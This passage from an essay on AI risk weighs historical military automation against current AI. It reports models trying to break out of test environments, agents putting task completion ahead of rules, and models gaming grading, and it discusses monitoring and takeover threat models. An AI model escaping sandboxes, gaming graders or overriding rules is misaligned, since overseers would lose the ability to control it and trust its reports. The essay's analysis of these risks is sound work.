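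Developers can retrain a model or stop it partway through a task without being present. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic introduced an automatic monitor for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It does not depend on users routinely approving actions, or on someone aborting at the last second, as the Patriot officer was expected to do.

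Finally, people can undo many of an agent's mistakes, but whether they can depends on the task as much as on the machine. Nobody can take back a false tip once the police have read it, or a stolen password once a stranger has used it. Anthropic's risk report sensibly treats reversible and irreversible threats separately.

### Whether the older record is reassuring

People with much the same evidence about current models disagree about how useful the past is as a guide. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI will transform society, but that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks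 with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

Parts of the older record support Kapoor and his co-authors. Westmoreland's automated battlefield arrived decades late, and fighter pilots kept their jobs despite Sandys's forecast. But these cases are relevant only if organisations absorb AI roughly as they absorbed weapons, which they had to buy, learn to use and fit into existing habits. That is doubtful for software. Anthropic could make automatic mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers without delivering any equipment. Even hardware can arrive quickly under wartime pressure, as the proximity fuze did when it went from a request to mass production in little more than two years.

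Kapoor and his co-authors must also assume that slow institutions will hold back harm more than they hold back efforts to correct it. The record on this is mixed. The US Army had Hawley's warning about Patriot crews for more than ten years before the accidents of 2003. Kapoor and his co-authors could fairly reply that this is why they want the institutions reformed.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, is far more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Vaid's agents and Mythos 5 give some support to the first half of that argument, since both put finishing the task ahead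 of the rules, but neither tried to take control of anything beyond the task.

Christiano must assume that the good outcomes in the older record are almost no evidence about takeover. That assumption is sound, because no mine or fuze could plan, deceive or resist correction. He must also assume that within three years models will be better at acting unnoticed than people are at detecting and correcting them. History gives reason to doubt that date, but not to expect an earlier or later one, since earlier forecasters erred in both directions.

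Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may score well on existing tests only because training taught them to pass. Without such a measure, neither side can use the older accidents to estimate the probability of an AI takeover.

The two views also concern different places. Slow adoption by hospitals, armies and banks could delay many of AI's effects on society, but it would do little to prevent harm inside the company that built a model, which can start using it without waiting for any outside institution. Anthropic's risk report treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use.
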